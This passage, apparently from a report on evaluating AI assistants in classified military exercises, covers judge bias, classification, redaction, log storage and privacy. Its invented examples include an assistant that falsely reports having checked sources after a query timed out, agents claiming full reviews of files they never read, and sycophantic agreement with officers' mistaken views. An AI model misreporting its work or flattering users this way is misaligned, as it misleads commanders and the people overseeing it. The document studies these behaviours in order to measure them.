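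The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often left files unread and then reported a full review, and a judge that received a thousand exchanges at once might do the same. To guard against this, analysts can send one exchange at a time and use an ordinary program to confirm that every exchange has a label. They can also test the judge on known cases, for example by deleting the warning from 100 good answers and counting how many of the altered answers it flags. This test probably overstates slightly how many real omissions the judge would catch, because a neat deletion may be easier to spot.

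Dubois and colleagues note that judges also sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which could decide a comparison between two suppliers' assistants. Using a judge from a different company helps with this bias. However, judges from different companies can be wrong even when they agree. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 of the airline tasks, at least six of which were sound.

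The checking is circular without labels from people. People also make mistakes, as the disagreement between the two human teams on nine tasks shows, but their mistakes are less likely to be the same as the assistant's. An officer who reads "max 30 t" in an engineer report and finds no limit in the answer can tell without a model that the warning is missing.

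## How do classification rules limit what can be kept and who can read it?

Only people who are allowed to read an exchange can label it, and on a classified network this excludes many of those who know most about studying models. *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), issued by President Obama and published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets the basic US rules. The Department of Defense's manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), last changed in January 2025, applies the order to the armed forces.

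### Levels, clearance and need to know

The order sets three levels of classification. Information is confidential if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The subjects that officials may classify include military plans and operations and the vulnerabilities of military systems.

A reader needs a clearance (an official finding that he is eligible for access), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Under the manual, he has a need to know if he requires the information for a lawful and authorised government function. A colonel with a top secret clearance therefore can't open the trial's log out of curiosity. A university researcher who kept a clearance from an old job can't open it either, unless the department gives him a task that requires the log.

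The manual lets commanders adapt some handling rules during combat and peacekeeping, but not during exercises. A field trial has to follow all the rules or obtain a waiver.

The staff also needs a reason to keep the log, because the manual allows units to keep classified material only when they need it to work effectively or when a law, treaty or regulation requires them to. The possibility that someone will have a question about the log later is a weak reason. The trial plan should state that evaluators need the full log, name the office responsible for it and set a date for reviewing whether to keep it.

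### How one sentence can raise a whole session

A document normally takes the classification level of its most sensitive part. The order requires authors to mark which portions are classified. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified information must carry the markings over to the new document.

Suppose the invented trial runs on a secret network, but most of its scenario is fictional and unclassified. On the fourth day, a major pastes one sentence from a real secret report into his third message. If he stays in the same conversation all day, the conversation history includes that sentence in each of the 37 exchanges that follow, so all 38 exchanges become secret.

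If ten of the 200 operators did this every day, each at a random point, about 200 of the day's 8,000 exchanges would become secret. The material could also spread between operators. If the assistant repeats the sentence in a draft and the major saves the draft to the document store, a search the next morning may put the sentence into a captain's input.

On an unclassified network, the same message would be a spill, which is classified information on a system not approved for it. Security staff normally isolate and wipe the affected files, which could remove the exchange from the log. The trial's staff should agree with security staff in advance to move a copy to an approved network before any files are wiped, and to record how many exchanges are removed.

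### Classification by compilation

Under the order, a collection of individually unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an additional association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the separate items don't reveal.

Suppose the exercise rehearses a real war plan under invented names. One officer asks how much fuel 40 tanks use in a day, another asks about the tides at a certain kind of port in the second week of a month, and a third asks how long a railway takes to move a brigade 300 kilometres. Each question reveals little on its own, but several thousand of them, sorted by date and staff section, might show where the force would land, in what order and how long its supplies would last.

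Timestamps, operator codes and exchange identifiers make the record useful to analysts, but they also connect questions to one another, which could reveal the plan behind them. Removing these details would lower the risk but leave analysts unable to group exchanges by operator or tell whether a report arrived before an answer.

A small random sample may not reveal a plan that the full log would, but analysts can't decide this on their own. If they extract material from a document classified by compilation, the manual requires them to consult the document's explanation of why it is classified. If that explanation isn't clear enough, they have to ask whoever produced the document.

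The staff can make this easier by having an authorised official write a classification guide before the exercise. The guide lists which facts and combinations of facts are classified, and at what level. It might allow extracts of up to 100 random exchanges without dates. The rules for writing guides are now in a separate Department of Defense manual, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025).

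### Researchers, analysis tools and coalition partners

The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident needed OpenAI's permission to read its transcripts. To read the log of a secret exercise, they would also need security clearances and a need to know, meaning an official task that requires the log. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies waive the need to know for historical research, but a study delayed until the trial counts as history would come too late to help anyone choose an assistant. A better route may be to work with another government agency, such as the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. An agency that has received a classified log can share it with cleared people elsewhere in government who need it, unless the originating agency has required its prior consent.

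Software that reads a secret exchange has to run on a system approved for secret material. This applies to the LLM judge, the replay software and the program officers use to enter labels. If the only approved judge comes from the same company as the assistant, analysts can't use a judge from a different company to guard against bias. If they tested the judge's accuracy on an unclassified network and the secret network has a different version of the judge, they have to test it again.

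Compilation can make a log more highly classified than any single exchange in it. If each exchange is secret but the complete log is top secret, a judge approved only for secret data might be able to label exchanges one at a time, but analysts would have to combine the results on another network.

The approval rules are changing too. Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) reports that a June memorandum set up a new government-wide framework for securing systems that handle classified information, with the National Security Agency as national manager. MeriTalk reports that the study of commercial AI that Emil Michael ordered in October will examine whether several military departments and agencies could share one security authorisation. Until they can, a team whose judge is approved on one network may have to seek approval again to use it on another.

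Coalition exercises further divide the log by nationality. Suppose a British major wrongly tells the assistant that a bridge will carry tanks, and his evidence is a British report that American analysts aren't allowed to read. The Americans can see his opinion and the assistant's agreement, but can't judge whether the report gave the assistant good reason to agree. British analysts would have the same problem with an answer based on a US-only document.

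Information from a foreign partner keeps its original marking or receives a US marking that protects it at least as well. Under the Department of Defense's security manual, only US officials can decide whether to disclose information to foreign governments, so neither a contractor nor the British team could make that decision on the spot. The participating countries should agree before the exercise on who can read the log, including the documents in the assistant's inputs.

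Analysts who can read only part of the log may also get a biased result. In the earlier estimate, the assistant endorsed 120 of the 300 wrong views that operators voiced, or 40%. Suppose 120 of the 300 exchanges are secret and the assistant endorsed the operator's view in 66 of them (55%), perhaps because officers turn to secret sources when the question is hard. It endorsed 54 of the other 180 (30%). Analysts without clearances would report 30%, and more unclassified exchanges of the same kind would only make them more confident in that figure.

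### What providers can see

When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can monitor how people use it. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days because it could see how the model was behaving. On an isolated classified network, the developer may not have that access, so the customer has to check how the model behaves.

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reported, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's agreement for GenAI.mil covered an unclassified network and that the company would need a separate agreement for classified ones. The article describes the networks and usage restrictions at issue, but not who may read the logs or how long prompts are kept. The agreements for classified networks followed in May.

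The department's plans for training models suggest what access it is prepared to allow. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that training would take place in accredited data centres. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would have access only in rare cases and with clearances. These terms cover training data rather than logs of use, but the department would probably not allow much more access to logs.

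Vendor access doesn't seem to be settled, since Michael's study also has to examine how vendors could reach customer data across classified networks. Staff planning a trial should therefore check their contract for who may read prompts and answers, where these are stored and when anyone may delete them.

### Working inside the network, or separating the log

The most complete remedy is to give cleared evaluators access to the network that holds the full log. They can then read the major's exact words, check the documents behind an answer and rerun the exchange. But few people have both a clearance and experience of this work, and getting someone a new clearance may take longer than the model stays in service.

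Evaluators inside also depend on the department for access and for permission to publish. Those who are contractors can't decide to declassify or release anything, because the Department of Defense's manual reserves those decisions for government officials.

Researchers without clearances could write the rubric, test a judge on unclassified examples and supply the code for cleared officers to run on the real log. The researchers wouldn't see which unexpected cases the rubric handled badly, so the officers would need enough training to recognise such cases and describe them in unclassified terms.

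A staff could also keep a separate log for each classification level and link the logs by exchange identifier. The unclassified log might contain the model version, the length of the answer and whether the query failed, while the secret log would contain the text. Executive Order 13526 similarly encourages authors to put classified material in an addendum when it makes up only a small part of a document.

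This would keep some data available to more people, but every link between the logs would have to be maintained, and the joined log could still be classified by compilation. Someone would also have to mark the text, which would take more than 1,300 hours for all 80,000 exchanges at one minute each. The scaffold could save some of that time by recording the existing marking of every passage it retrieves. It couldn't mark what officers type, and the assistant's answers would still need review because, according to the Department of Defense's manual, restating a classified passage can change its level.

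### Twin scenarios and published counts

An unclassified twin scenario has the same structure as the real exercise but invented places, units and figures. If the secret exercise contains an old engineer report, a database that times out and an officer who is wrong about a bridge, the twin has all three in a fictional country. Outside researchers can read all of the twin, and other laboratories can repeat the test.

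The designers have to change enough details in the unclassified twin to hide the original. If they keep the real distances, unit sizes and dates, a foreign analyst may be able to infer the plan from them. If they change too much, the questions may become easier, or the assistant may find more signs that it is in a test. The model on the unclassified network may also be a different version or have different standing instructions.

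Cleared staff can check for some of these differences by running the twin on both networks. Suppose the assistant's measured sycophancy is 25 percentage points on the secret network and 18 on the unclassified one, each with a margin of seven points. The margin on the difference is about ten points, so the results are compatible with no difference or with one as large as about 17 points. The staff would need more runs before treating one network as a substitute for the other. Even a close match would show only that the two systems behave alike on the twin, not that the twin resembles the real exercise.

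Publishing only counts and labels takes less work. If the staff released only the totals behind the earlier estimate of sycophancy, an outside statistician could check the arithmetic and the margin of error. But she couldn't tell whether "endorsed" included polite acknowledgements, or whether officers mostly gave opinions on hard questions.

To help with the first problem, a second cleared team could label a random sample without seeing the original labels, and the staff could publish the rubric and how often the two teams agreed. Readers would still have to trust both teams. Separate counts for hard and easy questions would help with the second problem.

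Even counts may be too sensitive to release. An enemy who knew that the assistant often repeats confident assertions from captured message formats could try to plant false assertions, so an official might reasonably classify the rate of such repetition as a vulnerability. Very fine categories can also reveal parts of the scenario. For example, a reader who sees "three false reports about port cranes" can infer that the plan involves a port.

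Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an organisation embarrassment. Officials therefore may not withhold a trial result just because it reflects badly on a supplier. A cleared evaluator who thinks the staff has classified a count improperly can challenge the decision. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the evaluator should receive an initial reply, or at least an acknowledgement, within 60 days.

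### How redaction can remove the evidence

Redacted extracts let outsiders read real exchanges. They work well for detecting some kinds of misreporting. For example, an analyst can see that a transport query timed out and that the assistant claimed to have checked all three databases, even if a censor has removed the battalion's name.

Redaction removes evidence of sycophancy more easily. Suppose the major writes, "Last night's drone pass shows new supports, so I'm certain the northern bridge will take our tanks. Which route should we use?" The drone flight is secret, so the censor removes the whole first sentence. The record then shows a neutral question about routes, followed by the assistant's claim that the northern bridge will carry tanks. A reader would take this for an ordinary factual error, because the major's opinion, which may have caused it, is gone.

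A redacted exchange may also end up in the wrong comparison group. Suppose operators voiced wrong views in 300 exchanges and censors removed those views from 100 of them, including 40 in which the assistant had endorsed the operator's view. An analyst who checks the 100 redacted exchanges for the same wrong claims would count them as cases in which nobody had voiced a view.

| | Operator's view visible | No view visible | Apparent sycophancy |
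|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 120 of 300 endorsed (40%) | 45 of 300 endorsed (15%) | 25 points |
| Redacted log | 80 of 200 endorsed (40%) | 85 of 400 endorsed (21%) | 19 points |

The model's conduct is the same in both rows.

Redaction can also make an honest answer look sycophantic. If the assistant had a secret engineer's report that the bridge could now carry 70 tonnes, it was right to agree with the major. But if the redacted record omits that report and keeps an old one with a 30-tonne limit, the assistant seems to have ignored the evidence to please him.

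Censors could replace the missing sentence with a note that the user had claimed, with certainty, that the bridge would carry tanks. The note lets analysts keep the exchange in the right group, but an outside analyst has to trust that "with certainty" is a fair description, and the strength of the user's wording affects how far models shift. The note may also be classified. At a minimum, every extract should show where text is missing and whether it contained an opinion, a source or an error message. Analysts should leave out exchanges where they can't tell what was removed, and report how many they left out.

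### The Pentagon's pilot of AI-assisted classification

Much of the work in these remedies is people deciding what each passage reveals. The Pentagon hopes to automate part of such work. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that a limited version is due within 180 days, or by early April 2027. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on the roll-out.

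If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single digital reference for original classification decisions, in which an authorised official first decides that something needs protection. It is supposed to solve problems the Air Force listed in an August notice: outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which AI models the pilot would use.

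Classifying a trial log mostly means applying existing decisions to new text. With a reliable digital reference, software could compare each passage with the current rules and suggest a marking. Reviewers might then prepare extracts in days, and fewer exchanges might be withheld because somebody marked them too high.

There could still be many errors. Suppose 4,000 of the trial's 80,000 exchanges contain secret material, and a tool misses 1% of them while wrongly marking 5% of the rest as secret. If nobody checked its work, 40 secret exchanges would go into the unclassified log, and researchers without clearances would lose 3,800 exchanges they could have read. Checking a random sample would give a fair estimate of how many exchanges were wrongly marked as secret, but would probably find few of the 40 that were missed.

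Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions but might also produce them faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together sensitive information from separate declassified items. A tool that examines exchanges one at a time would miss this, because no single question about fuel, tides or railways contains the plan. Somebody would still have to examine the whole set before releasing it.

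## How do storage and privacy limit the record?

A staff with permission to keep the whole log still has to store it, collect it from units with poor radio links and protect the officers whose words it contains. Text is small enough that storing it is hardly a problem, but other kinds of data can be thousands of times larger.

### How much space each kind of data takes

The invented trial's 1.6 billion tokens of input take up 6.4 gigabytes at about four bytes a token, and would fit on a cheap memory stick. If every exchange had four steps, as the captain's did, and the software saved a full copy of the input at each step, the total would be nearly 26 gigabytes.

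Much of this text is repeated, because each input contains the same system prompt and most of the same conversation as the one before. The software can store each passage once and keep an ordered list of the passages in each input. If 3,000 of the 20,000 tokens in a typical input are new, the inputs shrink to about 1 gigabyte. One damaged passage could then spoil thousands of records, so the staff should keep a second copy.

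The most expensive data are the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each of its layers for every token. Researchers study them for signs of information that a model processed but left out of its answer, such as a time-out message. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each with 8,192 values per token, and each value takes two bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes per token

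For 1.6 billion tokens, that comes to about 2.1 petabytes (2,100 terabytes), about 330,000 times the size of the text. The sizes below assume each of the 200 operators works ten hours a day.

| Data from the ten-day trial | Assumption | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, storing repeated text once | 3,000 new tokens per exchange | 1 gigabyte |
| Inputs in full | 20,000 tokens per exchange | 6.4 gigabytes |
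| Screenshots | One per exchange, 300 kilobytes each | 24 gigabytes |
| Audio from every desk | 20,000 hours at 32 kilobits a second | 290 gigabytes |
| Screen video from every desk | 20,000 hours at 1 megabit a second | 9 terabytes |
| Drone video | Ten feeds, day and night, at 10 megabits a second | 11 terabytes |
| Activations | 1.3 megabytes per token | 2,100 terabytes |

Analysts who have the model's files don't need to store activations, because they can run the logged inputs through the model again and recalculate them, apart from small rounding differences. A model of this shape has roughly 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Those files and the logged text can therefore be stored instead of the 2.1 petabytes of activations. If the provider of a commercial model doesn't share its files, analysts can't recalculate the activations afterwards,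 and staff can't collect them during the trial.

The staff also rarely need to keep complete video. A screenshot saved with each answer shows whether the officer could see a warning. For drone video, the staff can keep the frames that the model received or an officer opened, with their timestamps.

### Units with poor links

Suppose 20 of the operators work in a forward command post that has 64 kilobits a second available for sending the log. Their 800 exchanges a day contain 64 megabytes of input text. Sending all of it would take over two hours, and sending only the new text would take 20 minutes. A day of screen video from the same 20 desks would take about 130 days to send.

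If the model runs on a server in the rear, that server already has the full inputs and can log them. The command post only has to send what happened on the screens and what the officers did. If the model runs on a computer in the command post, the software has to store the whole record locally until the link allows an upload.

The software should delete a local record only after the central store has confirmed receipt and the hashes match. Ten days of text from this command post take up only 640 megabytes, so the recorder does not need the common shortcut of overwriting its oldest entries when a fixed amount of space fills up. Overwriting would lose records mostly during long outages, when failed tool calls are most common.

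When the link is slow, the software should upload sequence numbers, hashes and error codes first, since they take only a few hundred bytes per exchange and let analysts count what is missing. Answers, tool results and operator decisions should follow, then the new input text, and then screenshots. A courier can carry any video at the end. Within each group, the software should choose exchanges at random. If it sent exchanges with errors first and the link then failed permanently, errors would seem much more common in the central log than they were in the trial.

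A lost or captured device could expose the plan that the exercise rehearses. Public-key encryption, which uses one key to lock data and another to unlock it, limits the damage. The device needs only the locking key to write records, so exercise control keeps the unlocking key. Whoever finds the device can't read its stored log but may be able to read whatever is open on the screen. If the device also sends a running total of its exchanges every hour, analysts will know roughly how many records were lost.

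### Notice and the Privacy Act

Officers have little privacy on US military computers. A Department of Defense (2008) policy requires users to click through a banner when they log on, accepting that their communications are "not private" and that the government monitors them for purposes including investigating personnel misconduct. They don't consent to misconduct investigators searching their privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists or clergy. An officer who asks the assistant to help him write to his lawyer could put privileged text into the log, so the staff needs a procedure for sealing it.

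The banner probably gives enough notice for monitoring, but it's a poor notice for a trial because it mentions misconduct and doesn't explain that evaluators want to study the assistant. A separate notice should state what the software records, who will read it, for how long and for which purposes.

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies when a federal agency retrieves records about people by their names, or by numbers or symbols assigned to them. The Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023) is a public notice covering records of how people use the department's computers, including audit trails of their activities and details of the information they create, receive or alter. The listed purposes include investigating improper use, supporting adverse action against users and producing statistics on workload and network efficiency. They don't include studying a model's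 dispositions, so trial staff should ask the department's privacy office whether the trial needs another notice.

Replacing names with codes doesn't necessarily take the log outside the Privacy Act, because a code such as P-081 is also a symbol assigned to a person. The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a British major in a coalition exercise would have to rely on other rules. The Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* also exempts parts of these records from several of the Act's provisions, including the rights of access and correction. An officer who believes someone else's message was logged as his may therefore have no right under the Act to see the entry.

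### When a trial counts as research on people

The Defense Department applies the Common Rule, the federal rule protecting research subjects, through Instruction 3216.02. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A trial run only to decide whether to buy one assistant will often fall outside this definition, but a study of how officers respond to flattery, intended for publication, would probably fall within it.

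Whether a question needs an ethics review may depend on whom the data describe. A trial that measures both how often the assistant misreports and how often captains notice may need a review only for the second question, because it concerns people rather than software.

Where the rules require consent, superiors may not influence their subordinates' decisions about taking part. This rule is awkward to apply to a headquarters exercise, which officers attend under orders. One solution is to make the exercise compulsory but let officers refuse the research use of their records. If 30 of 200 officers refuse, they may well be the most sceptical users, so analysts should at least report how many refused at each rank.

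A trial can also become research later, when somebody wants to publish from a log that the staff collected for a purchasing decision. The Common Rule exempts some studies of existing records if the researchers record nothing that would readily identify a person and don't try to contact anyone. In a headquarters with a single engineer colonel, removing his name would still leave him identifiable. Before the exercise, the staff should get a written determination that also covers later analysis.

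### Appraisal and discipline

If the captain's superiors learn from the log that he changed "18 trucks are available" to "18 trucks confirmed" without opening a source, they might reasonably want to discuss it with him. But if the log can affect his next appraisal, he and his colleagues have reason to behave differently when they are recorded, which makes the log less reliable evidence about the assistant too.

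The effect on an estimate can be large. In the earlier example, operators voiced 300 wrong views and the assistant endorsed 120 of them (40%). Suppose 200 of those views were tentative, with 70 endorsed (35%), and 100 were confident, with 50 endorsed (50%). If fear of looking foolish leads the operators to withhold 80% of their tentative views, 40 tentative views remain, 14 of them endorsed. The assistant then endorses 64 of the remaining 140 views (46%), and its apparent sycophancy rises from 25 to 31 percentage points although its behaviour hasn't changed.

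Fear would also make the records of operator decisions unreliable. Officers might open sources just to be seen checking. In an interview, the captain might falsely claim to have confirmed the figure by telephone. An analyst who believed him would conclude that the false report had done no harm.

The armed forces have dealt with a similar problem for years in military aviation, where they analyse data from routine flights to find hazards before they cause accidents. Segura's *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* describes the Air Force programme as non-punitive and says it protects identities. The Air Force Safety Center's *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* reports that a department instruction requires such a programme for every fleet in every service.

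The Mobility Forum's *So, What Can I Do With MFOQA Analysis?* (2022) quotes the restrictions on using MFOQA data. The department's instruction forbids using the data to monitor performance in order to start downgrading or decertifying a crew member. The Air Force's instruction also forbids using it for adverse personnel action or for any monitoring of individual performance.

The programme has produced results that individual reports could not. The Mobility Forum's *Proactive Safety* (2025) describes how one person reported a hazard involving an aircraft's take-off warning system. Analysts then checked the flight data for about 28,000 take-offs over twelve months. In about a third of them, the crew had used a power setting at or below the one in the report, so the warning might not have protected them as intended. The finding justified changes to the flight manual and plans to modify the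 fleet. Without the routine data, the report might have looked like an isolated case of a badly followed checklist.

A trial needs this kind of protection even more than a flight programme does, because officers can avoid the log by telephoning instead, while pilots can't fly without producing flight data. The aviation rules don't cover staff assistants, but the department's standard user agreement lets the government restrict its own use of monitored data. The trial plan could therefore rule out using the log for appraisals or discipline. It should also name the exceptions, such as evidence of a serious crime, because officers will lose trust if the staff promises full protection and then breaks that promise.

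Officers may also worry that outsiders will read the records. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) reminds its personnel that the Freedom of Information Act applies to prompts and outputs that qualify as government records. The Act has exemptions for classified material and personal privacy, so an outsider who requested the text wouldn't necessarily get it.

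### How long the staff has to keep the log

The Army's memo requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs, iterations and feedback, and manage them as potential records. If they follow it fully, they will keep much of what an analyst needs, including the discarded answers. The memo also tells personnel to minimise data collection. The staff can do both by recording all the text that passes through the assistant and leaving out cameras and corridor microphones.

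Civilian software developers often leave user content out of logs by default, as OpenTelemetry's conventions do. GitLab's *LLM logging*, a guide for programmers working on its platform, forbids logging user inputs or complete prompts containing user data without explicit permission. A contractor could easily follow the same practice in a military trial.

Federal records law doesn't automatically protect the log. In August 2026 the National Archives, which decides when agencies may destroy their records, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an audit trail becomes one depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it. An audit trail that the agency merely retains isn't necessarily a record,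 but it becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation.

Even federal records may not be kept for long. The National Archives allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. A records officer could reasonably decide that the assistant's input was intermediary and the finished refuelling plan was the later record. The officer could then delete the failed query, which is the only evidence that Run B differed from Run A.

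The guidance lists separate schedules for records of testing AI systems and for records of auditing and evaluating them. The staff should therefore identify the full log as a test and evaluation record in the trial plan, and agree on this with their records officer before the first exchange.

Rules on security logs also set minimum retention periods, but they are a weak safeguard for a trial. The Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires civilian agencies to keep such logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The previous rule required 30 months in total, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a blog post from a company that sells log software. An analyst with a new question 18 months after an event would still have had the logs under the old minimum, but might not under the new one.

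The budget office dropped the old rule because most agencies had found it impractical and too expensive to keep vast quantities of logs without a clear use. That is a fair objection to recording all the traffic on a large network, but it hardly applies to 6.4 gigabytes of text. The new rule excludes national security systems and some Defense Department systems, so it wouldn't cover a trial on a secret network. Even where the rule applies, an agency could meet its requirements without keeping the text of any prompts.

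### Zero-retention terms and the EU's rules

Some model providers offer business customers zero-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after replying. This suits a headquarters that wants to keep its plans secret, because the provider keeps no copy that someone could steal.

The terms don't stop the staff from keeping its own copy, but analysts will depend on that copy alone. They can't later get from the provider any instructions it added on its servers, its safety filters' decisions, or the full reasoning trace if it returned only a summary. If those items matter, the contract should require the provider to send them with each answer. Relying on the provider's storage is not much safer, because the National Archives doesn't necessarily treat text that an outside platform passively holds as received by the agency.

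The EU AI Act's logging duties exclude systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army would not have to keep logs from an AI system it used only to draft movement orders. The duties cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to rank job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Once the duties take effect, the companies that provide the systems and the organisations that use them will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

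The exclusion may matter less in practice than it seems, because many staff assistants would not count as high-risk even in a civilian office, and a duty to record events does not require recording complete inputs.

### Studying the log without exposing the officers

The staff can protect the operators' privacy by replacing their names in the log, limiting who can read it, or showing analysts only summaries and counts. The choice of method affects which questions the analysts can answer.

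| Method | Questions analysts can still answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | Does the assistant agree more readily with senior officers? Do a few people account for most of the wrong views? Was "I checked" true? | Readers can recognise people from their jobs or their writing |
| Restricted access to the original text | All of these, and whether the answer changes in a replay | Few people can do the work, and outsiders can't verify it |
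| Aggregate analysis | Which behaviours are common? How often does a behaviour that analysts defined beforehand occur in each large group? | Rare cases disappear, and nobody can check or replay a single exchange |

Replacing names with codes preserves the most evidence. If rank and role together would identify someone, the staff can merge them into broader groups, such as "major or above". Analysts could still compare senior with junior officers, but not colonels with majors. One person outside the chain of command should hold the list that links codes to names, and destroy it once the interviews are over. Once the list is destroyed, nobody can link an officer's behaviour in this trial to his behaviour in the next.

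Names also appear inside the messages. Replacing "Colonel Harris" with "Colonel A" throughout keeps the rank, which may have influenced the assistant, whereas deleting the whole signature block would remove it. But even a small change to the text can change a model's answer, so replays should use the original wording. Most analysts should probably get the altered text, while a few people run replays on a sealed original.

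Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, is an example of aggregate analysis. A model summarises each conversation without personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries and describes each group, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. In a field trial, this could reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, such as many conversations in which the assistant changed its estimate after an objection.

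It would be much worse at finding misreporting. A summary of the captain's exchange might include only his question about moving a battalion and the answer that 18 trucks were available, and omit the time-out. Even if the summaries included such failures, the 80 false reports might be spread over 20 subjects, about four in each, and a minimum group size of 25 would hide all of them from the analysts.

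Analysts can avoid this by asking the model the same questions about every exchange, such as whether a tool call failed and whether the answer disclosed it, and releasing only the totals. They would then see that 80 of the 2,000 exchanges with a failed call contained a false report. Someone with access to the original text would still have to check the model's labels.
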